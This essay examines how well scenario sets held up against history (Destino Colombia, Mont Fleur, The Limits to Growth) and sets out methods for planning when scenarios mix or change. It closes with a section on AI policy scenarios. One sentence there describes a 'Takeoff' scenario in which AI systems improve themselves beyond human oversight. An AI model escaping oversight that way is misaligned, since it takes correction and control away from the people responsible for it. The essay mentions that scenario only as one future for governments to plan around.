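The Centre for Future Generations' stories run as late as 2032, so it is too early to say how well they describe the period. A group of Colombians wrote an older set of scenarios in 1997, and a former president of Colombia has said that it came true in stages. If he is right, this is a real case of scenarios following one another.

### Destino Colombia

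In the 1990s Colombia's army, left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and drug traffickers were fighting a decades-old war. In 1996 the businessman Manuel José Carvajal and the politician Juan Manuel Santos called a meeting of national leaders to ask whether they would write scenarios together. Adam Kahane, who had worked on scenarios at Shell, led the resulting project, Destino Colombia, and describes it in *New Stories Can Generate New Realities* (The Systems Thinker). The team met three times in 1997, for ten days in all. It included military officers, businesspeople, peasants, trade unionists and paramilitaries, and four guerrillas took part by telephone, three of them from prison. The organisers left out drug traffickers and members of the sitting government.

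The team agreed on four scenarios:

- In When the Sun Rises We'll See, Colombians leave their problems alone and the country slides into chaos.
- In A Bird in the Hand Is Worth Two in the Bush, the government and the guerrillas negotiate a compromise.
- In Forward March!, a public tired of violence supports a government that sets out to crush the guerrillas by force.
- In In Unity Lies Strength, the country changes from the bottom up, towards mutual respect and cooperation.

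The third story reflected the view of a landowner who told the team that he didn't trust the guerrillas and thought a stronger military campaign was the best hope. Most of the team hoped instead for a negotiated peace.

The claim that the scenarios came true in turn goes back at least to 2007, when Antanas Mockus, a former mayor of Bogotá, told Kahane that Colombia had been going through them. President Andrés Pastrana, who took office in 1998, had tried and failed to negotiate a settlement, as in A Bird in the Hand. The failure frustrated voters, who elected Álvaro Uribe in 2002, and he was carrying out something like Forward March! by 2007. Mockus wanted to know how to bring about the fourth scenario.

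Santos became president in 2010. In a speech two years later, he called the scenarios "more prophetic than academic" and said that the fourth was beginning. He went further in a later interview with Kahane (2021), in *Facilitating Breakthrough on Peace*, saying that the document "was exactly what happened" and that it had drawn the path towards peace "in different stages".

### One order out of twenty-four

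Four scenarios can follow one another in 24 different orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If the team had announced an order in 1997 and historians had later confirmed it, the chance of getting it right by luck would have been about 4 per cent.

The team's members disagreed about which scenario was preferable, according to Kahane (2016) in *Reos Partners’ Peace Work Recognized by 2016 Nobel Prize Laureate*, so they presented the four as alternatives and didn't predict an order. Mockus and Santos later matched the scenarios to periods. Santos had helped to start the project, and by 2012 he was describing his government's programme as the best of the four scenarios.

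Even if the usual numbering counts as a prediction, very little of it is surprising. In Kahane's accounts, neither man gives a period for When the Sun Rises. A president is likely to compare his own programme with the most attractive scenario, so In Unity Lies Strength would probably have come last whatever happened before. The only remaining match is that Pastrana's talks came before Uribe's campaign, which was one of only two possible orders.

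| Scenario | What Mockus or Santos matched it with | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| When the Sun Rises | No particular period | There is no match to check |
| A Bird in the Hand | Pastrana's talks, from 1998 | The talks failed, and a peace agreement with the main guerrilla army, the FARC, came only in 2016 |
| Forward March! | Uribe's presidency, from 2002 | The campaign didn't defeat the FARC |
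| In Unity Lies Strength | Santos's presidency, from 2010 | Santos negotiated while the army went on fighting, and voters rejected the agreement |

Santos was more careful in 2012 than in 2021. In 2012 he said that A Bird in the Hand had been tried without success, and that this had led to "some of the characteristics" of Forward March! A chapter in *A Post-Neoliberal Era in Latin America?* supports his 2012 account. It says that Uribe's government couldn't defeat the FARC, but that weakening them was undoubtedly one of the factors that led to the peace talks in Havana.

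The fourth match is the least convincing. Santos told Kahane that he had negotiated as if there were no terrorism and fought terrorism as if there were no negotiation. He had been exchanging messages about peace with the FARC's leader when a commander reported locating the leader, and Santos approved an operation against him. Santos later put the peace agreement to a referendum and lost, which he says helped others divide the country. In *Colombia in 2019*, political scientist Angelika Rettberg lists the continuing drug trade among the issues that dominated politics three years after the agreement.

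The Santos years can be read as a hybrid of the second and third scenarios, A Bird in the Hand and Forward March!, respectively. Santos's government signed a deal with guerrillas, which seems closer to A Bird in the Hand than to a change in the country's mentality from below. As in Forward March!, it also kept up military pressure until they signed. Santos himself said something similar in 2012. He said that Pastrana had relied more on love than on power, that Uribe had done the opposite, and that he himself wanted to combine the two.

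The scenarios still followed one another in a looser sense. Failed talks gave way to a military campaign, which gave way to talks under military pressure. But the last step partly returned to an earlier scenario, so the country didn't simply move through the list.

### Foresight or a blueprint

Mockus had another explanation for the match between Forward March! and Uribe's policy. He suspected that some businesspeople and landowners had judged this scenario the best and proposed it to the government as a blueprint. If they did, the match is evidence of the scenario's influence, but weak evidence of its writers' foresight.

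The landowner wanted a stronger campaign before the team had written its scenarios, and presumably he wasn't alone. Uribe may simply have responded to that demand, without any help from Destino Colombia.

The project seems unlikely to have had a large influence on policy. Rettberg's evaluation for the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, *Destino Colombia* (2006), found that it had built trust between people from very different backgrounds and had mattered a great deal to them personally, but had only a minor effect on public policy. As an example of the personal effects, Kahane describes a paramilitary commander from the team who learned that his own side was about to kill a Communist leader, also from the team, and argued until his chief called off the killing. Rettberg published her evaluation four years into Uribe's presidency, when the supposed blueprint would already have been in use.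 A private proposal to the government could have escaped her notice, but nobody has shown that there was one.

The same uncertainty affects most scenario projects. In a foreword to Kahane's *La planificación transformadora por escenarios* (2016), the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden writes that clients often struggle to trace any visible action back to the scenario work. Kahane admits he often doesn't know whether his projects succeeded.

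### Mont Fleur

Kahane had come to Colombia because of his earlier work in South Africa. According to *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* in Deeper News, a South African group worked on scenarios in 1991 and 1992, while the country was negotiating the end of apartheid, and a newspaper published them in July 1992. The economist Pieter le Roux had started the project at the University of the Western Cape. Kahane's article describes the 22 participants as coming from across the political spectrum, but the original newspaper supplement, which his consultancy Reos Partners hosts in a Spanish version, places the group slightly left of centre.

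The four scenarios cover 1992 to 2002, and three decisions separate them:

- Do the parties negotiate a settlement? If they don't, the government continues to represent only a minority. This is Ostrich.
- If they do, is the transition quick and decisive? If it is slow and hesitant, the country is in Lame Duck.
- If the transition is quick, does the new government choose economic policies that it can keep up? If it doesn't, the result is Icarus, in which, as DNA India's *Flight of the Flamingos* puts it, a popular government spends hugely on public works and crashes the economy. If it does, the result is Flight of the Flamingos, with democracy and growth that everyone shares.

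This set is easier to check than the Colombian one because each answer rules out at least one scenario. After the 1994 election, in which all adult South Africans could vote, Ostrich was no longer possible unless somebody undid the settlement. But Icarus and Flamingos both begin with that settlement and a quick transition. A citizen in 1994 couldn't have told which of the two she was in, because the decision that separates them had not yet been made.

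Later commentators mostly say South Africa followed the Flamingos scenario. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, says the scenario described the careful budgets and growth of the Mandela and Mbeki years in advance "with some accuracy". DNA India says the country took this path "in many ways". Both are right to qualify the claim. Thabo Mbeki was president until 2008, six years after the scenarios end. Flamingos also includes growth that reaches everyone, and South Africa is still among the most unequal countries in the world. The outcome matched Flamingos only partly at best, since the budgets fit the scenario much better than the distribution of income does.

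The case for influence is stronger here than in Colombia, because some participants went on to run economic policy. Mail & Guardian names as participants Trevor Manuel, who later became finance minister, Tito Mboweni, who later became governor of the central bank, and Derek Keys, who was finance minister in the last years of white rule. In Thought Leader, Manuel recalls that Keys sat down with him and others who were trying to understand Icarus and its dangers. DNA India concludes that the scenarios greatly influenced the policies of the African National Congress (ANC), which won the 1994 election, but adds that the party didn't take those policies directly from Mont Fleur.

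But South African leaders were hearing many scenarios. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* mentions other sets from the early 1990s, sponsored by Nedcor and Old Mutual and by the financial group Sanlam, and an earlier set, made public in 1986, that offered the country a "High Road" and a "Low Road". Ilbury, in *Beyond the State*, analyses that earlier set as a campaign by the mining company Anglo American to shape how South Africans thought about politics. If ANC leaders became more cautious about spending, it is hard to say which of these exercises influenced them, or whether they would have done so anyway because of the state of the public finances.

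Warnings are also hard to judge against what happened, because people can praise them whatever the outcome. If the new government had overspent and crashed the economy, people could have praised Icarus as an accurate forecast. That didn't happen, and people praise Icarus for preventing it. To justify that praise, we need some reason to think that the government would have overspent without the scenario, such as minutes in which ministers drop a spending plan because of it.

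### The Limits to Growth

Unlike the two national sets, which contain few numbers, *The Limits to Growth*, published by Donella Meadows and three co-authors in 1972, consists largely of them. It uses a computer model called World3, in which population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution affect one another over two centuries. In the "standard run", industry has to put more and more of its capital into extracting scarce resources. Output and food supply then fall, followed by population, all in the twenty-first century. Meadows and her co-authors also ran the model assuming better technology, or a deliberate decision to stabilise population and industry.

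In *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (2008), Graham Turner compared three of these scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted the data better than the technology scenario or the stabilised world.

Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) used newer data and four scenarios from a later version of the model. The closest fits were now the technology scenario and a variant of the standard run with twice the natural resources. The stabilised world again fitted worst. In the doubled-resources scenario, growth continues until pollution causes a collapse, whereas in the technology scenario output declines without a collapse. Herrington explained that the scenarios don't separate much until about 2020, so the data couldn't yet show which one the world was following.

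Suppose one economy grows continuously at 3 per cent a year. Another starts at nearly the same rate but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 20 times its original size.

| Years from the start | Steady growth | Growth towards a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 20.1 | 10.3 |

After 30 years the two differ by about 7 per cent, which measurement error can easily hide, but after 100 years one is twice the size of the other. Someone who thought the two equally likely at the start should still think them roughly so after 30 years of excellent data.

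We don't know which World3 scenario the world is following, if any. The scenarios can't be coexisting, because World3 has only one figure each for the whole world's population and industrial output. When scenarios do coexist, data on separate countries or sectors will show where each one holds. More detailed data on the same growth won't help much if the scenarios haven't diverged yet, so a researcher has to wait or look directly at the causes that will eventually separate them, such as how much capital it takes to extract resources.

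A good fit during the years of growth is weak evidence for the later collapse. But the data do count against the stabilised world, which diverges earlier because people in it deliberately limit births and industrial output.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues instead adjusted the model's parameters to fit the historical data more closely. Growth in the recalibrated model still went too far and ended in collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. This shows that the collapse doesn't depend on the exact parameters of 1972. Nebel and colleagues kept the equations that produce the collapse, so their work doesn't test those equations.

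### Matching after the event

People who know how a story ended tend to think they could have predicted the ending. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that one of the four had happened, and they judged that outcome more probable than people who knew only the account did, whichever outcome he named. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome made little difference.

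Scenarios are hard to compare with the past, and loose ones are harder because they can fit many periods. Santos listed the main features of When the Sun Rises as loss of state authority, more violence, a fragmented territory, and rising poverty and inequality. A reader could find most of them in many periods of Colombian history, including some long before 1997.

Suppose each of four scenarios has ten features, and each feature has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in a given decade, whatever the scenario's merits. For simplicity, suppose also that the features are independent. If a reader requires only three matching features, a particular scenario will fit 83 per cent of the time, and at least one of the four will fit 99.9 per cent of the time. If she requires eight, at least one will fit only about 5 per cent of the time. The difference comes entirely from how strictly she reads the scenarios,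 and people who match scenarios to periods afterwards seldom say how strict they were.

The reader can also choose where a period begins and ends. Pastrana's presidency looks like A Bird in the Hand if she focuses on the talks. But Plan Colombia, an American aid programme that paid for a large military build-up, took effect in 2000, while the talks were still going on, so the same years could also be the start of Forward March!

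### What a fair test would need

In a fairer test of Destino Colombia, researchers would first write down, from the 1997 text alone, what has to happen for a scenario to count as having occurred. For A Bird in the Hand, they might require a signed agreement between the government and a guerrilla army that both sides keep for at least two years. For Forward March!, they might require the guerrillas to lose half their fighters within five years without signing anything. Pastrana's talks would fail the first criterion, and the 2016 agreement might meet it. If Uribe's campaign met the second criterion, Forward March! would have come before A Bird in the Hand, the reverse of the order Mockus saw.

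The people who apply the criteria shouldn't be the authors, the facilitator or a president. Grading by the authors, as with *AI 2027*, is better than no grading but lacks this safeguard. Each coder would read a summary of every year, without the politicians' names if possible, and decide which scenario it fits. Coders would need to be able to answer "none" or "more than one", or else the test would rule out coexistence from the start. They also have to agree more often than they would by chance. If two coders agree about 80 per cent of the years but would have agreed about 50 per cent by guessing, they have achieved 30 of the possible 50 percentage points above chance, or 60 per cent. If they get much less than that, the scenarios are probably too vague to test.

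The coders should also work with a rival set, without knowing which set is real. The rival could be four stories that someone else writes using only pre-1997 newspapers, or even the Mont Fleur stories with the names changed. Lame Duck, the Mont Fleur story in which a settlement leads to a slow and indecisive transition, might describe Colombia after 2016 at least as well as In Unity Lies Strength does. If so, the original stories would have matched more because they were loose than because they were good.

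Numerical scenarios, such as those from World3 or climate research, can be compared with a much simpler rival. A researcher could assume that the growth rates of the 1960s continued unchanged, and check whether this fits the data for 1970 to 2000 as well as World3's standard run does. If it does, the standard run's fit gives no support to the most interesting part of the model, in which growth undermines itself.

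Researchers shouldn't test only the scenario sets that people already talk about. Four scenarios can follow one another in 24 different orders, so an order announced in advance would match events by luck once in 24 times. If 24 countries wrote four scenarios each, and events followed them in random order, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one country got the whole order right. That country's set would become famous, and few people would hear about the other 23. Researchers should therefore choose which projects to test before anybody looks at how the scenarios turned out.

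## Planning when scenarios mix and change

Planners usually test a plan by asking how well it would do in each scenario. If the scenarios can mix or follow one another, this test can lead them to choose the wrong plan.

Suppose the council of the invented city has to rebuild its streets in 2030. Under a rigid plan, it checks whether most people drive their own cars or ride in shared vehicles, then rebuilds every street in concrete to suit that pattern. The work costs 15 and brings benefits of 20, spread evenly over thirty years, so the plan scores 5. Under a flexible plan, the council lays kerbs that workers can move in a weekend and signs only short contracts. This costs more for the same benefits, but the council can adjust, so the plan scores 3 whatever happens.

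| What happens from 2030 to 2060 | Rigid plan | Flexible plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cars throughout | 5 | 3 |
| Fleets throughout | 5 | 3 |
| A switch from one to the other after 15 years | −5 | 3 |
| A lasting mixture, in which 60 per cent of streets follow the pattern the council built for | −3 | 3 |

The rigid plan does best in both pure scenarios, so a council that tested only those would choose it. But if the city switches from one scenario to the other halfway through, the council spends 15 and gets benefits of only 10. In the mixture, it gets 60 per cent of 20, or 12.

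If we ignore the mixture and call the chance of a switch halfway through s, the rigid plan scores 5(1 − s) − 5s, or 5 − 10s, on average. This is less than the flexible plan's 3 once s is above 20 per cent. Flexibility works like insurance, since the flexible plan scores 2 points less than the rigid one if nothing changes and 8 points more if the city switches. A city in Cars has a 66 per cent chance of leaving that scenario within thirty years, if we use the invented chances given earlier for moves from decade to decade.

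The rigid plan does even worse when a mixture is possible. Even if the chance of a switch is only 10 per cent, the rigid plan loses once the chance of a mixture is above 12.5 per cent.

Assuming a score of 3 in every case is generous, though. Movable kerbs let the council turn parking into pick-up bays. But in the hybrid where households rent their cars to the fleet operator during the day, a street needs pick-up bays by day and parking at night, and the council won't move the kerbs twice a day. A flexible plan works for the changes planners thought of, so they should also test it on hybrids.

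### Signposts

The council can adjust in time only if it notices that the city is changing. Planners therefore choose signposts in advance. These are observable events or measures that would be evidence for one scenario over another. Suppose the signpost is that the fleet operator opens a second depot by 2035. The planners think this has a probability of 0.8 in Fleets, 0.4 in Cars and 0.6 in a lasting mixture of the two, and they initially consider the three futures equally likely.

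If the depot opens, they multiply each future's starting probability by the probability that the depot would open in that future, then scale the results to add up to 100 per cent. Because the starting probabilities are equal, they can divide 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 by their sum, 1.8.

| Future | At the start | If the depot opens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleets | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| Cars | 33% | 22% | 50% |
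| Lasting mixture | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Whether or not the depot opens, the result is evidence about Fleets and Cars but not for or against the mixture. This weakness is common because planners choose signposts to separate the pure scenarios, and a sign that is likely in one and unlikely in the other will often have a probability about halfway between the two in a mixture. Planners who had left out the mixture would have raised the probability of Fleets from 50 to 67 per cent when the depot opened.

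Planners can detect a mixture by watching more signs. Suppose there are ten, each with the same probabilities as the depot and independent of the others within each future, and six of them appear. The probability of the mixture then rises from 33 to about 56 per cent, because six is midway between the eight signs planners would expect in Fleets and the four they would expect in Cars. Planners who considered only the pure scenarios would put Cars at 56 per cent and Fleets at 44, and would probably conclude that they needed more data.

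Ten independent signs are hard to find, since one growing operator can cause most of them. A single sign of the mixture itself is easier to choose, such as a large gap between the centre and the suburbs in the share of trips by car. If the gap has a probability of 0.9 in the mixture and 0.2 in each pure scenario, seeing it raises the probability of the mixture from 33 to 69 per cent. The planners would still have to measure the gap for years to learn whether the mixture is stable, because shares can change slowly. In the earlier equation for competing kinds of transport, a 60 per cent share grew by only about one percentage point in the first year, which an ordinary travel survey could easily miss.

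A signpost also needs a trigger, the value at which the council will act. If the council acts on a single sign like the depot, it will detect Fleets 80 per cent of the time, but in Cars it will raise a false alarm 40 per cent of the time. If it waits for two independent signs, false alarms fall to 16 per cent, but it detects Fleets only 64 per cent of the time.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* lists five criteria for signposts and their critical values: measurability, timeliness, reliability, "convincibility" and institutional connectivity. The last two matter because a signpost that satisfies the planners doesn't help much if the councillors don't believe it, or if nobody has the job of acting on it.

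### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making develops the idea, described earlier in the quarrel over climate scenarios, of starting with a policy and looking for futures in which it does badly. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps, which planners repeat until they settle on a plan:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
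2. Analysts run a computer model of the plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They use statistics to find the conditions that separate the runs in which the plan fails from the rest.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, and compare what each version costs with what it prevents.

In the city, the planners would vary which pattern comes first, when it ends and how much of the city it covers. They would find that whether Cars or Fleets comes first makes no difference to the rigid plan. The rigid plan beats the flexible one only if it delivers more than 18 of its possible 20 in benefits, so the first pattern has to hold across the whole city for more than 27 years, or in more than 90 per cent of the streets for all thirty. To discover this, the planners would have to include runs in which the patterns mix and change, because the rigid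 plan would win every run if all thousand were pure scenarios.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale in a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it decided to meet growing demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but did not consider climate change. Two years later RAND helped it use the method to re-examine this plan. The analysts tested the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about the period to 2030. They counted it as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate.

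The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 cases. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, but only when they occurred together: at least 10 per cent less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3 per cent in the amount that soaks down to the groundwater, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. Scenarios that changed one factor at a time would have missed this combination.

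RAND then tested an adaptive version. The agency would start with the same investments, but every five years it would compare projected supply and demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a set threshold. This reduced the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra recycling and storage of surplus water at the start. That plan failed in 25 cases.

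However, a fixed plan that included every improvement from the start removed almost all the failures. The agency didn't choose it, because it would have been the hardest to carry out. Lempert and colleagues ranked the plans by difficulty because they had no better data on costs. So the results show that an agency can avoid most of the failures without building everything at once, but not that flexible plans are safer than fixed ones.

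The analysts chose the 200 cases to cover a range of assumptions and didn't claim to know how likely each one was, so the 25 failures don't imply a 12.5 per cent chance of failure. The simulated agency also always acts when the gap crosses the threshold, whereas a real board may delay the decision.

### Changing plans at set thresholds

Robust decision making identifies the conditions that would make a plan fail. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, concentrate on what planners should do next when such conditions arrive. Their method has ten steps, which come down to this:

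- Planners define success in numbers, and look for futures in which present policy would fall short.
- They list possible actions and estimate how long each would go on meeting the target. Haasnoot and colleagues call the end of this period the action's sell-by date, and it differs between scenarios.
- They draw a map like that of an underground railway. Each action is a line, and the stations show where planners can change to another line before the first one stops working.
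- They choose a few preferred routes, and decide what to do now, what to postpone and how to keep the postponed actions possible.
- They choose signposts and triggers, carry out the first actions and start monitoring.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry periods. They simplified the problem heavily and presented the results only as an illustration. They estimated that current policy would provide enough water for about 30 years, and that small improvements would add about ten. Raising the lake by 1.1 metres each spring would provide enough until after 2100, but it would damage shallow habitats and require higher dikes, and nobody would need it before about 2080. So they suggested using water more efficiently now and setting building rules that leave room for a higher lake later.

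Sell-by dates depend heavily on the target. New model results suggested that present policy could last about 50 years instead of 30 if a shortage once in ten years was acceptable. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers sometimes choose to keep such targets vague. Without a numerical target, planners can't tell when an action has stopped working.

London had adopted such a plan, Thames Estuary 2100, a year before their paper came out. It covers flood defences along the Thames, including the Thames Barrier, whose gates close against high tides. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, checks the plan's indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update came in 2023, and the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes.

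| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the defences upstream of the Barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the Barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the new or improved system working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Time needed to plan the downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

Sea level is the obvious signpost for such a plan. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), an early review, found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan projected. But the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) says the sea was rising at about the rates in the original plan, so the 2070 date could stand. Its reason for acting sooner upstream is instead that the agency was closing the Barrier more often.

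The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that if the Barrier closes too often, engineers can't maintain it properly and it becomes less reliable. Higher walls upstream let the agency leave it open on more high tides. An Environment Agency press release instead attributes the earlier deadlines to accelerating sea level rise. The two explanations overlap, because a higher sea causes more closures. But if the partnership is right, someone who had watched only the sea level might have left the date at 2065.

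The deadline for deciding about the Barrier moved for another reason. The agency had learned something about how long institutions take, which measurements of the sea would not have shown, and it wanted more time for planning and approval before construction.

The review shows that an organisation can maintain a pathways plan for a decade and change its dates in response to evidence, but it can't show that London is safer than it would have been under an ordinary plan. Haasnoot and colleagues cite an older argument that following a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works unless someone runs a competing plan in parallel, which isn't possible for London.

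### What these methods cost

Both methods work best with a fast computer model. RAND's study of federal terrorism insurance used thousands of model runs and had 17 uncertain factors. Even if each factor had only three possible values, there would be about 129 million combinations, so analysts have to sample them and may miss a rare one that matters. Haasnoot and colleagues had no fast enough model of the lower Rhine, so they relied on experts and earlier studies.

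Waiting for a signpost also takes time that planners may not have. If a tram line takes 12 years to build and the city will need it in 2045, the council has to decide by 2033, when the signs are still weak. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a lasting change is very hard to detect, although changes in sea level, population and land use are easier to see.

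A government may also fail to change course when the time comes. De Botselier, Groen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms*, conclude that the Dutch Delta Programme, the national flood safety programme, doesn't offer enough protection beyond 2050. The programme's guide to adaptive planning used the IJsselmeer example. An adaptive programme doesn't need to have built its defences for 2070 already if the government can still change course in time, but lock-in is a reason to doubt that it can.

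Flexibility does the most harm when an early commitment would make a scenario last. Developers are more likely to build flats beside a tram line than beside a bus route that the council may cancel in five years. Suppose the chance of a switch is 30 per cent if the council keeps its options open, but only 10 per cent if it commits. A planner who applied the 30 per cent to both plans would give the rigid plan an average of 2 and reject it. With the correct 10 per cent, it averages 4 and beats the flexible plan's 3. So planners have to estimate how likely a switch is under each plan, rather than assume that their choice doesn't affect it.

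### Advice to governments about AI

Studies of AI scenarios give governments similar advice in more general terms. The Centre for Future Generations, whose five AI scenarios each branch into two endings, advises policymakers to test their options against a range of futures and look for policies that hold up. It also recommends more resilience in cybersecurity, the economy, public information and institutions. It supports openly available AI models because they encourage innovation and keep power from concentrating, provided governments also build strong defences against misuse.

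These are reasonable priorities, but the centre's takeaways list areas to strengthen rather than specific policies, and don't cover how any policy did in the ten endings, in a mixture of scenarios, or in a switch from one to another. A switch could matter a great deal for open models, which help Europe to compete in The Agent Economy but arm criminals in Decentralised Mayhem. If the world moved from something like the first scenario to something like the second, governments could stop requiring openness, but they couldn't recall models already published. Better cyber defences would be useful both before and after the switch.

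Testing a policy on switches between scenarios wouldn't take enormous effort. With five scenarios, there are 20 possible switches, or 16 if nothing follows Takeoff, the scenario in which AI systems improve themselves beyond human oversight. Researchers could rule out some as impossible and score the policy on the rest.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, has published two scenarios called AI Pathways. In one, people get most of the benefits of advanced AI from powerful, controllable tools. In the other, called d/acc, progress is decentralised and democratic and favours defensive technologies. The two could easily coexist, since a decentralised group can build a tool. In its announcement, the institute invites people to discuss which futures are worth pursuing, but it doesn't recommend policies to governments or describe testing any policies.

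Together with Metaculus, a forecasting website, the institute has published questions about milestones in each scenario, which come close to being signposts. But a forecast that a milestone has a 70 per cent chance doesn't make it a useful signpost, because it may be equally likely in both scenarios. The forecasters would also need to estimate its probability if the tool scenario prevails, if d/acc prevails, and if the world ends up with some of each.
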